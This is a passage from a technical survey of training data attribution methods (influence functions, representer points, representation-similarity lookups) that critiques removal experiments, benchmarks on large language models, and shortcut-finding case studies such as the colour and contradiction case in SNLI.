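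Suppose a network gives a test input probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so it predicts the first class. If we take this prediction as the label, the test error is (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The table compares three training examples.

| Training example | Error $e$ | $e \cdot e'$ | $h \cdot h'$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close, same label, well fitted | (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.0075 | 0.9 | 0.00675 |
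| B: less close, same label, poorly fitted | (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| C: close, different label, poorly fitted | (0.6, −0.8, 0.2) | −0.45 | 0.9 | −0.405 |

A lookup by dot product would rank A above B, but B's influence score is about 33 times as high. The network already gives A's label a probability of 0.99, so another training step on A would hardly change the weights. C is as similar to the input as A, but a training step on C would make the prediction less likely.

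Similarity therefore ranks examples in the same order as this score only when the examples have about the same error. This is roughly true within each class at the start of fine-tuning, when the last layer is new and all three classes get similar probabilities. Every example of the first class then has an error of about (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the dot product $h \cdot h'$ alone determines the order within the class. As training continues, the network fits some examples sooner than others, and the two orders can differ.

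The factor of 33 describes the finished network, and it may understate what A contributed earlier. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) calls this problem a low-loss penalty, meaning that gradient-based methods systematically overlook training examples with a low loss, even when those examples were influential. TracIn reduces the problem by adding up scores from checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Suppose that A had the same error as B at two earlier checkpoints, with everything else in the table unchanged. With equal step sizes, A's total over the three checkpoints would be about 0.82 and B's would be 0.675, so A would rank first. This correction is only approximate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that estimates from a few selected checkpoints may be inaccurate.

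The calculation also simplifies the lookup, because Rajani and colleagues rescaled each dimension and used Euclidean distance. Their neighbours need not be the examples with the largest $h \cdot h'$. The last layer also accounts for only part of an example's effect, since training on A changed the earlier layers too, and those layers produce the representations we are comparing.

Some evidence suggests that the last layer is a poor place to estimate influence. In a small news classifier, Yeh and colleagues found that gradients from different examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 at the last layer, compared with 0.035 at the first. They argue that many examples therefore get large scores that mostly cancel out, and they recommend using the first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this. In tests on two larger language models, estimates from early layers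 were consistently worse at identifying related training data. Estimates from the last attention layers were usually worse too, so these results don't support using the last layer either.

### When a prediction is an exact sum of similarities

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a network's class scores are exactly a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples if its last step is linear and its training meets two conditions. The training loss must include a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ on the size of the last-layer weights, with $\lambda$ above zero. Training must also reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but this doesn't have to be the lowest point of the loss. The earlier layers can be arbitrarily deep and complicated.

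The proof is short. Leave out the constants $b$, which the theorem doesn't treat separately. At a stationary point, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^i (h^i)^\top + 2\lambda W = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i e^i (h^i)^\top$$

Multiplying $W$ by the representation of a new input gives its class scores:

$$W h' = \sum_i \alpha^i \,(h^i \cdot h'), \qquad \alpha^i = -\frac{e^i}{2\lambda n}$$

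Each training example's contribution to a class's score is its similarity to the input multiplied by a weight for that class. The weight is positive for the example's own label and negative for the others. Yeh and colleagues call the examples representer points and describe them as excitatory if they raise the score and inhibitory if they lower it.

The weights again come from the errors. In the table above, A would add $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ to the score of the first class and B would add $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, both divided by $2\lambda n$, so B again adds about 33 times as much as A. However, a network usually fits most of its training examples well, so there may be many more examples like A than like B. A thousand examples like A would together add 9, while ten like B would add 3, before the same division. Close, well-fitted examples can therefore matter a great deal as a group, even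 though closeness is a poor guide to which individual examples matter.

Inhibitory examples can explain mistakes that the closest examples of the predicted class would not. In one case, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images contained antelopes alongside other animals but were labelled as the other animals. This gave Yeh and colleagues a plausible reason why the network had failed to recognise a small antelope.

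Few existing networks meet the conditions exactly. For an already trained network, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty so that it reproduces the original network's outputs. The weighted sum then explains the refitted network, which closely imitates the original. On CIFAR-10, the outputs computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual outputs, and the whole procedure took less than a minute.

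The theorem divides the trained network's scores into an exact sum over training examples, but B's term in that sum is not the causal effect of training on B. If we removed B and retrained, the errors on the other examples would change, and so would the representations, which the theorem takes as given. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points are more numerically stable than influence functions but depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions use the entire model.

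### Cost and reliability

A similarity lookup does not measure influence, which is a problem if we want to know how training examples affected a prediction. The main arguments for using one anyway are that influence estimates require a lot of computation and, in deep networks, are often wrong.

Most of the computation comes from the Hessian. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient directly. They still must repeat this for every test input and then compare the result with the gradient of every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) say in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that this can take several hours for a single test input. A nearest-neighbour lookup avoids these gradient calculations.

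Rajani and colleagues report that their lookup is about 300 times faster than influence functions on datasets with fewer than 2,000 examples, and that the gap grows with larger datasets. They give this figure in their introduction, but the main text has no table of timings. The ratio also depends on the version of influence functions they used. Faster versions include FastIF and a later algorithm that, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, sped up the calculation by three to four orders of magnitude. A lookup is still much simpler to compute, but I would not treat 300 as a lasting estimate of its speed advantage.

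Inaccuracy is a more serious problem than slowness, because a slow but accurate method would still be worth using for a few important predictions. Koh and Liang got useful estimates for one small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

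Basu and colleagues ran their smallest experiments on a dataset of flower measurements. They removed training examples, continued training from the existing weights, and compared the order of the actual effects with the order of the estimated ones. For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. In another comparison, widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They computed the Hessian exactly in these experiments, so errors in approximating it can't explain the lower correlations.

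Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that such tests compare influence scores with the wrong quantity. As Hammoudeh and Lowd describe their argument, influence functions don't closely estimate the effect of leaving an example out and retraining from scratch. They accurately estimate something closer to the effect of removing the example while keeping the network's other predictions near their current values. This makes the scores more meaningful, but it weakens the causal claim that a reader is likely to take from them. A score can show that an example supports the prediction, given the current network, without showing that training without the example would have led to another prediction.

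Removing one training example at a time can also fail to show which examples are responsible for a prediction. Garima and colleagues point out that if the training data contains two copies of an example, deleting one is likely to have no effect because the other remains. Leave-one-out influence would then be close to zero for each copy, even if the prediction depends on having at least one of them. A nearest-neighbour lookup would return both. For datasets with many near-duplicates, it may therefore be better to start a causal test from a group of neighbours than from a ranking of individual influences.

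We have to choose between a reliable measurement of similarity and a less reliable estimate of influence. Treating similarity as evidence of influence requires assuming that a training example is influential if it is close to the test prediction in some feature space. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) state this assumption in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*. They found low overall agreement between methods based on gradients and methods based on representations.

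### Claiming only similarity

Another option is to retrieve similar training examples without claiming that they influenced the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model they designed to be interpretable. Their system retrieves the training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the model's output. They call this training data attribution but specify that they mean similarity: "We do not claim training influence". They note that claiming influence would require estimating what would happen under retraining.

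They consider a result meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representations. This is automatically true when the same encoder is used for retrieval and prediction. Rajani and colleagues' lookup meets this standard, except that it rescales the vectors.

I think this is the right default for a nearest-neighbour explanation. The claim is still useful because the neighbours can suggest a shortcut for a person to test, but a developer can't use it to decide which examples to delete or relabel to change the model's behaviour. In Madsen and colleagues' system, a developer instead corrects an output by strengthening or weakening the concepts the model uses to compute it, without retraining.

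## Experiments on whether retrieved examples account for predictions

If a network depends on the examples a lookup retrieves, training it without them should change its predictions. A removal test checks this by deleting them, retraining the network from scratch and measuring how its predictions change.

### Removing the examples retrieved most often

Rajani and colleagues deleted a single set of examples for the whole dataset. They fine-tuned BERT on the 1,666 original SNLI pairs and counted how often each pair appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours of the other training pairs. They then deleted the pairs that appeared most often, retrained BERT from its initial weights, and averaged the results over three random seeds. As a control, they deleted the same number of random pairs.

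Deleting the most retrieved 10% of pairs, about 167, reduced accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random pairs. Increasing the deletion from 10% to 30% reduced accuracy by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random pairs. Deleting the most retrieved pairs therefore reduced accuracy almost four times as much as deleting random ones in the first step, but only one and a half times as much in the second.

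This is reasonable evidence that these pairs matter to the model as a whole, although three seeds are few and the main text doesn't give the spread between them. Rajani and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the model's prediction for a specific test example is closely tied to that example's neighbours. The experiment doesn't support this, because it deleted the same pairs for every test input and measured only overall accuracy. The predictions that changed may have been for inputs with none of the deleted pairs among their neighbours. Comparing inputs that lost many neighbours with inputs that lost none would have tested the claim.

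Alternatively, the deleted pairs may have been hubs, meaning points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. With 1,666 lists of 16 neighbours, each pair appears in 16 lists on average, but some may appear in hundreds and others in none.

Hubs can arise from a point's position alone. After Rajani and colleagues' normalisation, every dimension has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training set. If the vectors have $D$ dimensions, the average squared distance from training example $i$ to all $n$ training examples is

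$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert \tilde{h}^j - \tilde{h}^i \rVert^2 = D + \lVert \tilde{h}^i \rVert^2$$

With 768 dimensions, the average squared distance is 1,268 for an example with a squared length of 500 and 1,768 for an example with a squared length of 1,000. The example closer to the centre has an advantage in most lookups, whatever the input is about. It may still not be among the 16 nearest, because the vectors of a trained classifier also form clusters, and each cluster can have its own hubs.

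If the deleted pairs were hubs, accuracy could have fallen even if no individual prediction depended on its own neighbours. Examples near the middle of a class tend to be typical of it, and a network may learn the task less well without them. The deletion may also have upset the balance of labels. If each label has about 555 pairs and all 167 deleted pairs had the same label, only 388 pairs with that label would remain. Deleting random pairs with the same mix of labels would have been a better control.

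Hubs are also poor explanations, because a reader learns little about a particular prediction from a training pair that appears in 500 lists. It would help to show how many other lists each neighbour appears in, since a reader can't see this from a single list.

### Removing the neighbours of a single prediction

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested individual predictions on 500 random test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found each image's nearest training images by cosine distance at the last layer. For each test image, they deleted its k nearest neighbours, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the predicted label changed. They did the same with the k training images that had the largest estimated influence. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

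| k | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influence | MNIST, neighbours | MNIST, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 23 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 23.2 | 19 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 22.8 | 22 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 23.4 | 19 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 21 | 0.8 | 0 |

About a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions changed after one neighbour was deleted from the 50,000 training images and the network was retrained, but most of these changes may have come from retraining alone. Training involves chance, so two networks trained on the same data will disagree about some images. This would explain why deleting 20 neighbours changed no more labels than deleting one, which is hard to account for if the deletions caused the changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri had no control for this, such as retraining on the full training set or after deleting random images.

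The losses support the same conclusion. Deleting a test image's nearest training images should raise its loss, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 fell at every value of k, and the loss rose for only about 30% of the images. This suggests that the retrained networks differed from the original in some way unrelated to the deleted neighbours. On MNIST, the average loss did rise slightly at every k. Yadav and Chaudhuri explain the lack of a trend by arguing that the remaining training images contain enough information to replace the deleted ones, unless the test image is noisy or an outlier.

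The comparison with influence functions is weak for a different reason. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri used only 100 test images for it, froze every layer except the last, and searched for influential images in a subsample of 1,000 training images. That is 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, so a random subsample of that size would include the most influential image for a given prediction only one time in 50. They suspect that the subsampling explains why the two methods had such similar results.

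Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, ran a removal test with a random control. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, using 6,920 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative and 10,000 pairs from MNLI. For each of 50 random test inputs, they deleted the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted label fell.

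| Examples deleted | Reviews, 50 deleted | Reviews, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Neighbours, Euclidean | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Neighbours, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

Deleting an input's 500 nearest neighbours lowered the probability far more than deleting 500 random examples. Compared with Rajani and colleagues' test, this is much better evidence that neighbours support the specific prediction they are meant to explain. It also fits the earlier calculation that close, well-fitted examples can matter a lot as a group even when each contributes little.

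However, 500 examples are 7% of the review data and 5% of the MNLI sample, which is too many to read as an explanation. Deleting 50 examples gave mixed results. On the reviews, deleting Euclidean neighbours, the kind that Rajani and colleagues retrieve, had no more effect than deleting random examples. On MNLI it had more effect, with a fall of 0.102 compared with 0.039 for random examples, whose results had a standard deviation of about 0.02. These experiments don't show that the closest four or 16 examples are responsible for a prediction.

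The control also doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the label. Most of an input's 500 nearest neighbours probably share the predicted label, so deleting them makes that label rarer in the training data. If all 500 came from one of the two review classes, and the classes were about equal in size, that class would lose roughly one example in seven. Deleting 500 random examples with the predicted label would show how much of the fall comes from similarity rather than from the label.

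### Cheaper tests that can rule a method out

Removal tests require many training runs. Hanawa and colleagues designed their tests as minimal requirements, so passing one proves little, though failing counts against a method. The tests check whether the ranking depends on training, whether the top example has the predicted class, and whether it comes from the same original class as the test input after classes are merged. They ran the tests on six datasets of images, texts and tables, with up to 500 test inputs and ten repetitions each, and also included methods that compare gradients. All four methods in this table passed the first test.

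| Method | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer vectors, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients because it did best. Its near-perfect score for the same class is less impressive than it looks, though. For a linear classifier, the cosine between two gradients is

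$$\cos(e, e') \, \cos(h, h')$$

where $e$ and $h$ are again the prediction error and the representation. An error vector is negative only at the example's own label. If two examples have the same label, the first factor can't be negative, but if their labels differ, it can. The method therefore uses the training labels, which a lookup by representation ignores. A lookup that searched only among training examples with the predicted label would score a perfect 1.

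The test with merged classes is fairer because all the original classes within a merged class share a label. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by the error factor alone, the score on this test was about the same as chance. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) puts chance at one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten classes. Last-layer similarity scored well above chance, and the cosine of gradients scored higher still, though both scores varied widely between experiments.

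Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked first for many different inputs. These examples are also hubs, but because their gradient vectors are long rather than because they are close to the centre. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, influence functions retrieved an image of the right class 10% of the time, which is chance level. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so it avoids this problem.

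Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same weakness in BERT. They inserted a random token into each training example, used the altered text as an input, and checked whether a method ranked the original first. On the film reviews, Euclidean distance did so 99.9% of the time, the cosine of gradients 95.9%, and influence functions 0.01%. The dot product between representations did so only 0.73% of the time, so a similarity lookup can have the same problem if it doesn't control for the length of the vectors.

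An influential example need not resemble the input, so these failures don't show that influence functions estimate influence incorrectly. Hanawa and colleagues intended the same-class test to measure how plausible an explanation looks to users.

The test of whether a ranking depends on training concerns the model itself, but it is easy to pass. Last-layer cosine similarity passed overall, even though its rankings in trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.24 on MNIST and 0.60 on a dataset of image segments. Much of the ranking on the image segments therefore existed before training.

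### How closely similarity and gradient rankings agree

If similarity were a good substitute for influence, both measures would rank the training examples in roughly the same order. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked this for BERT with 100 test inputs and 500 training examples from each task. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

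Similarity methods correlated only modestly with gradient methods, which agreed much better with each other. Influence functions ranked training examples in nearly the same order as a plain dot product of gradients, which suggests that the Hessian made little difference. Using the gradients of BERT's top five layers also gave much the same ranking as using the last linear layer alone.

Given these agreements, the gradient methods can run much faster. Computing influence over the top five layers took about five minutes per test input, while the last-layer version took less than 0.01 seconds and a similarity lookup took less than 0.0001 seconds. The lookup was thus around three million times faster than the five-layer version but only about 100 times faster than the last-layer version, so speed is a much weaker reason to choose similarity when last-layer gradients are enough.

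Low agreement between rankings doesn't show which is better, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested the methods on a known shortcut, the lexical overlap that HANS targets. They took HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment and measured how much the premise and hypothesis overlapped in the training examples each method ranked highest. If overlap had misled the model, the training examples behind the errors should have high overlap. Average overlap was 0.56 for the nearest neighbour by Euclidean or cosine distance and 0.55 for the cosine of gradients, compared with 0.43 for influence functions and 0.40 for random examples.

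Neighbours from a general-purpose sentence encoder that wasn't fine-tuned on the task scored 0.38 or 0.39. The overlap therefore came from the fine-tuned model's representations and not just from the content of the sentences. This supports using neighbours to find candidate shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the retrieved examples taught the model to rely on overlap.

### Representation similarity in large language models

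The removal tests above usually take too much compute for large language models. Researchers instead fine-tune a model on mixed data where they know which group of examples should matter for a given output, then check whether a method finds that group.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared three approximations of influence with RepSim, a baseline that ranks training examples by representation similarity. They fine-tuned two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

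In one task, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with up to 230 harmless ones, then asked which training examples were responsible for a harmful response. In other tasks, a training example counted as correct if it came from the same category as the input, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic problem. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example belonged to the right group. For influence, it gives the best result from the three approximations.

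| Task | Llama 2, RepSim | Llama 2, influence | Mistral, RepSim | Mistral, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 97.7 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 21.2 |
| Emotion, 5 categories | 88.5 | 33.2 | 92.2 | 43.8 |
| Sentence changes, 10 categories | 100 | 39.0 | 100 | 54.1 |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.0 |

RepSim was better in every row, often by a wide margin. In the first task, random choice would pick a harmful example 8% of the time, so the influence estimates for Llama 2 were no better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute the poor influence estimates to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence, since a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour.

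RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the list. Li and colleagues also measured coverage, which for a group of n correct examples is the share of them that a method ranks in its top n. With 20 harmful examples among 250, RepSim's coverage was 51.3% for Llama 2 but 16.1% for Mistral. For Mistral, the top 20 contained about three harmful examples on average, compared with between one and two by chance. That is enough to show what kind of data is present, but far too few for someone who wants to delete all of it.

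A bigger problem is that these tasks define the right answer by category, and examples in a category resemble each other. There is good evidence that the harmful examples mattered as a group. After training on the mixed data, Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful prompts, compared with under 1% after training on harmless data alone. But a method could find these examples by matching their topic, so RepSim's success doesn't show that it can distinguish examples that changed the model's behaviour from others on the same topic that didn't.

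*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes this kind of success harder to achieve. Its three tasks are selecting useful training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing a factual statement to the training texts that support it. It includes representation similarity as a baseline that isn't meant to measure influence.

In the toxicity task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed with 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version adds safe refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style and subject but train the model to do the opposite, and the attribution methods performed substantially worse with them included. For factual tracing, Jiao and colleagues paraphrased some of the texts so that a method couldn't succeed by matching words.

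No single method was best across all three tasks, and in some applications simple baselines, including a language model used as a classifier, matched or beat the attribution methods. A method's success at finding harmful data is therefore weaker evidence that it measures influence, since a classifier can also find harmful data without using the fine-tuned model's gradients or representations.

Results also depend on the choice of input. In a test with planted triggers, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that RepSim scored 0.492 when the input contained the trigger and 0.075 when it did not, while random selection scored 0.105. Similarity can find training examples that share a feature with the input, but it has nothing to match if the input lacks that feature.

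Another approach is to train representations specifically for attribution, as Sun and colleagues do with AirRep in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2026). Schoenegger and Roth list this paper among the studies that compared their estimates with influence measured in training experiments, which is a stronger test than checking whether the retrieved examples come from the right category.

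### Equal scores from different rankings

Schoenegger and Roth compared attribution methods with each other instead of scoring them on tasks. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to eight billion parameters on each of five datasets, and ranked 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The 12 methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states (as RepSim does), vectors from separate embedding models, or word overlap.

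The experiments measured agreement between methods in three ways. Representational alignment compares which documents two methods' vectors place close together. Functional alignment is the correlation between their full rankings of the documents. Cross-method predictability measures how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

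Methods within a family mostly had similar vectors and could predict each other's pairwise choices. Their full rankings agreed less well, and only the embedding models had consistently high correlations with each other. Across families, agreement was low on all three measures. The only pairs from different families with a predictability above 0.65 combined word overlap with embedding models. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, lower than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT. These patterns changed little between models.

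This can be true even though earlier work found that methods from different families do about equally well on the same tasks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents are relevant to an output, and two methods both rank those 20 at the top but order the other 980 independently at random. Both get a perfect score on a task that checks only the top 20, yet the Spearman correlation between their full rankings is only about 0.06. Two methods can also get equal scores by finding different documents, for example if one finds ten of the 20 and the other finds the remaining ten.

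Schoenegger and Roth suggest instead that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the ranking of the whole training set. They present this as a hypothesis for future work and did not measure task performance themselves. One difficulty is that a ranking consists only of pairwise comparisons, so if two methods order most pairs the same way, their full rankings must be correlated.

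Their measure of predictability can hide this. For each input, they fitted a logistic regression with one feature, the difference between two documents' scores under one method, to predict the other method's choice. Such a regression can learn to follow the first method's order or to reverse it, so its accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If predictability is high while the average correlation is close to zero, the likely reason is that the two methods agree on some inputs and have reversed orders on others. Schoenegger and Roth found this combination for a Hessian-based method and simpler gradient methods. For a person looking for the training data behind an output, a reversed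 order is the opposite of agreement.

Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 pairs of neighbour lists to find out what the documents had in common. Word overlap often matched repeated phrases in the instructions. In the maths data, one input broke its solution into steps. The gradient method's neighbours for that input did the same, while RepSim's neighbours shared a format without steps. In some lists from the gradient, RepSim and embedding methods, refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date. These subjects are unrelated, but neither kind of answer involves solving a task.

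## Shortcuts found by inspecting the neighbours of misclassified examples

When a network misclassifies an input, the training examples closest to that input may have something in common that explains the mistake. Rajani and colleagues used this idea to look for shortcuts in BERT. They read the training pairs nearest to a misclassified pair of sentences, guessed which pattern linked those pairs to the wrong label, and checked the guess with a second method. They describe one case about colours, supported only by printed examples, and one about the word "not", which they also support with numbers.

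### Checking a guess with LIME

The second method was LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It estimates how much each word in an input pushed the network towards its prediction. For a text, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted, runs each copy through the network, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Let $z_j$ be 1 if a copy keeps word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f(z)$ be the network's probability for the predicted label. LIME looks for the weights $v$ that minimise

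$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - v_0 - \sum_j v_j z_j\Big)^2$$

where $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original text. It also limits how many words can have a non-zero weight, so that a person can read the result.

Suppose the probability of contradiction averages 0.8 over the copies that keep the word "white" and 0.5 over those that delete it, and the other words are equally common in both groups. "White" then gets a weight of about 0.3.

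LIME is a sensible check on a neighbour lookup because it uses neither the stored vectors nor the training examples, so if both methods point to the same words, they have done so in different ways. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's results depend on a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs on the same text can give different weights. The choice of method matters too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared four popular ways of highlighting important words and found that settings that earlier work had dismissed could reveal simple word-based shortcuts better than the recommended ones.

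LIME has a further problem specific to NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. "Black" in a hypothesis may matter only because the premise contains "purple". LIME's formula gives each word a single weight, so it can't represent this dependence between words.

### Colours and contradiction

In the first case, the premise is that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumped into the air. The hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground, which follows. BERT, fine-tuned on the 1,666 original SNLI pairs, classified this example as a contradiction.

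The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all their premises mentioned colours:

| Premise | Colours in the premise | Why the hypothesis contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxers fighting | Purple | It gives both boxers black trousers |
| A woman drinking in a crowd | Purple, black | Her bottle is plastic, not glass |
| A woman with two dogs | Purple, brown, black | She has three dogs |
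| A young lady running past a cone | Purple, black, orange | She is walking calmly |

Rajani and colleagues suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. LIME gave the colour words high weights, which supported this. They then trained BERT on the original pairs and on counterfactual revisions, which crowdworkers had made by editing each pair just enough to change its label. This second model got the misclassified pair right, and LIME no longer gave the colour words high weights.

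For this one pair, the LIME result is reasonable evidence of a problem. A shirt's colour is unrelated to whether someone's feet are touching the ground, so deleting "white" should not change the prediction much.

Another possible explanation is that BERT made the mistake partly because the hypothesis contains "not". Negation is a well-known sign of contradiction in SNLI, although none of the four neighbours contains that word. The second model's neighbours make this explanation more plausible. All four are entailments with a negated hypothesis, such as a premise about two boys playing ball and a hypothesis that they are not dancing, and only one mentions a colour. The counterfactual data may therefore have corrected the prediction by changing how BERT handled negation in this kind of sentence.

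Rewriting the hypothesis without "not", as "A man's feet are off the ground", would help to separate the two explanations. If BERT still predicted contradiction, the word "not" could not be the whole cause. If it predicted entailment instead, the colours would be a less likely cause.

### How often neighbours agree by chance

Colours are common in SNLI because its premises are photo captions, which often describe people by their clothes. Suppose 40% of the training pairs that could appear as neighbours mention a colour. If the four neighbours were independent draws, all four would mention one with probability $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%. Someone who inspected 100 errors would expect to see this two or three times even if colours played no part in the predictions.

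The true figure may be higher than 40%, because six of the 12 other neighbours that Rajani and colleagues print for their two cases mention a colour. This sample is small and not random, but if the true figure were 50%, the chance of four out of four would be about 6%.

A reader is also rarely looking for one pattern chosen in advance. Colours, numbers, clothing, negation, animals and many other features could all catch the eye. With ten independent features that each occur in 40% of pairs, the chance that all four neighbours share at least one of them is

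$$1 - (1 - 0.4^4)^{10} \approx 0.23$$

The number of errors inspected matters for the same reason, but Rajani and colleagues don't report it. BERT got about a quarter of the SNLI test set wrong. At a similar error rate, it would get about 2,400 of the 9,842 validation pairs wrong. At a rate of 2.6%, around 60 of these errors would have four neighbours with colours by chance.

In the colour case, all four premises mention purple, which is harder to explain by chance. Even if one pair in 20 had a premise that mentioned purple, four pairs drawn independently would all have one only about six times in a million. The neighbours were probably close together partly because BERT's vectors encode purple, or something that goes with it, such as a particular way of describing clothes.

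That still doesn't show that BERT used colours to predict the label. The lookup rescales every dimension, so two pairs can be neighbours because of a feature that barely affects the class scores. It is also odd that the misclassified pair itself mentions white and orange but not purple.

A base rate would show whether a pattern among the neighbours is more common than expected by chance. It should come from training pairs with the predicted label, since last-layer neighbours mostly share that label anyway. If 45% of all training contradictions mention a colour, but 80% of the neighbours of inputs wrongly classified as contradictions do, the difference needs explaining. It would also help to look at the neighbours of correctly classified inputs. If 80% of those mention a colour too, the pattern does little to explain the network's mistakes.

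An intervention would test whether the network uses the feature. For example, one could delete or swap the colour words in several hundred pairs where they don't affect the correct label, and count how many predictions change. Changing other adjectives in the same way would provide a control. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this kind of test with film ratings.

### Base rates and interventions for an image classifier

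In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cissé (2017) studied the "basketball" class of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied a perturbation attack to images of basketball. They called the images that resisted ten steps of the attack "prototypes" and those that the network misclassified after one step "criticisms".

| Images of basketball | At least one black person | At least one white person |
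|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The prototypes and criticisms differ in opposite directions from the base rate in the training images. Stock and Cissé then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every photograph with a black person as basketball and gave the others different labels. Stock and Cissé show only a few pairs, and such photographs can differ in other ways, but this tests the suspected link between skin colour and the basketball label much more directly than looking at prototypes alone.

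Papernot and McDaniel applied their nearest-neighbour method to one of these images, which shows Barack Obama throwing an American football and for which the network predicts "basketball". They found the ten closest training images of basketball at the last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three showed white players.

This is weak support for the racial bias. Black players appear in 53% of the training images, so ten images picked at random would include at least seven showing a black player about 23% of the time. Many of the neighbours also showed a ball in the air that resembled the football in colour and position.

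Papernot and McDaniel therefore cropped the football out of the image. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images of that class all showed white tennis players on grass, often dressed in white and with a hand in the air. Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions, so it can't alone explain the "basketball" prediction. But cropping also changed the framing, and one image can't show how much the ball matters in general. Papernot and McDaniel reasonably present the ball as an additional explanation that doesn't rule out the bias.

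The neighbours suggested a cause that someone looking only for racial bias might have missed, and the crop then provided the evidence for it.

### Negation after counterfactual augmentation

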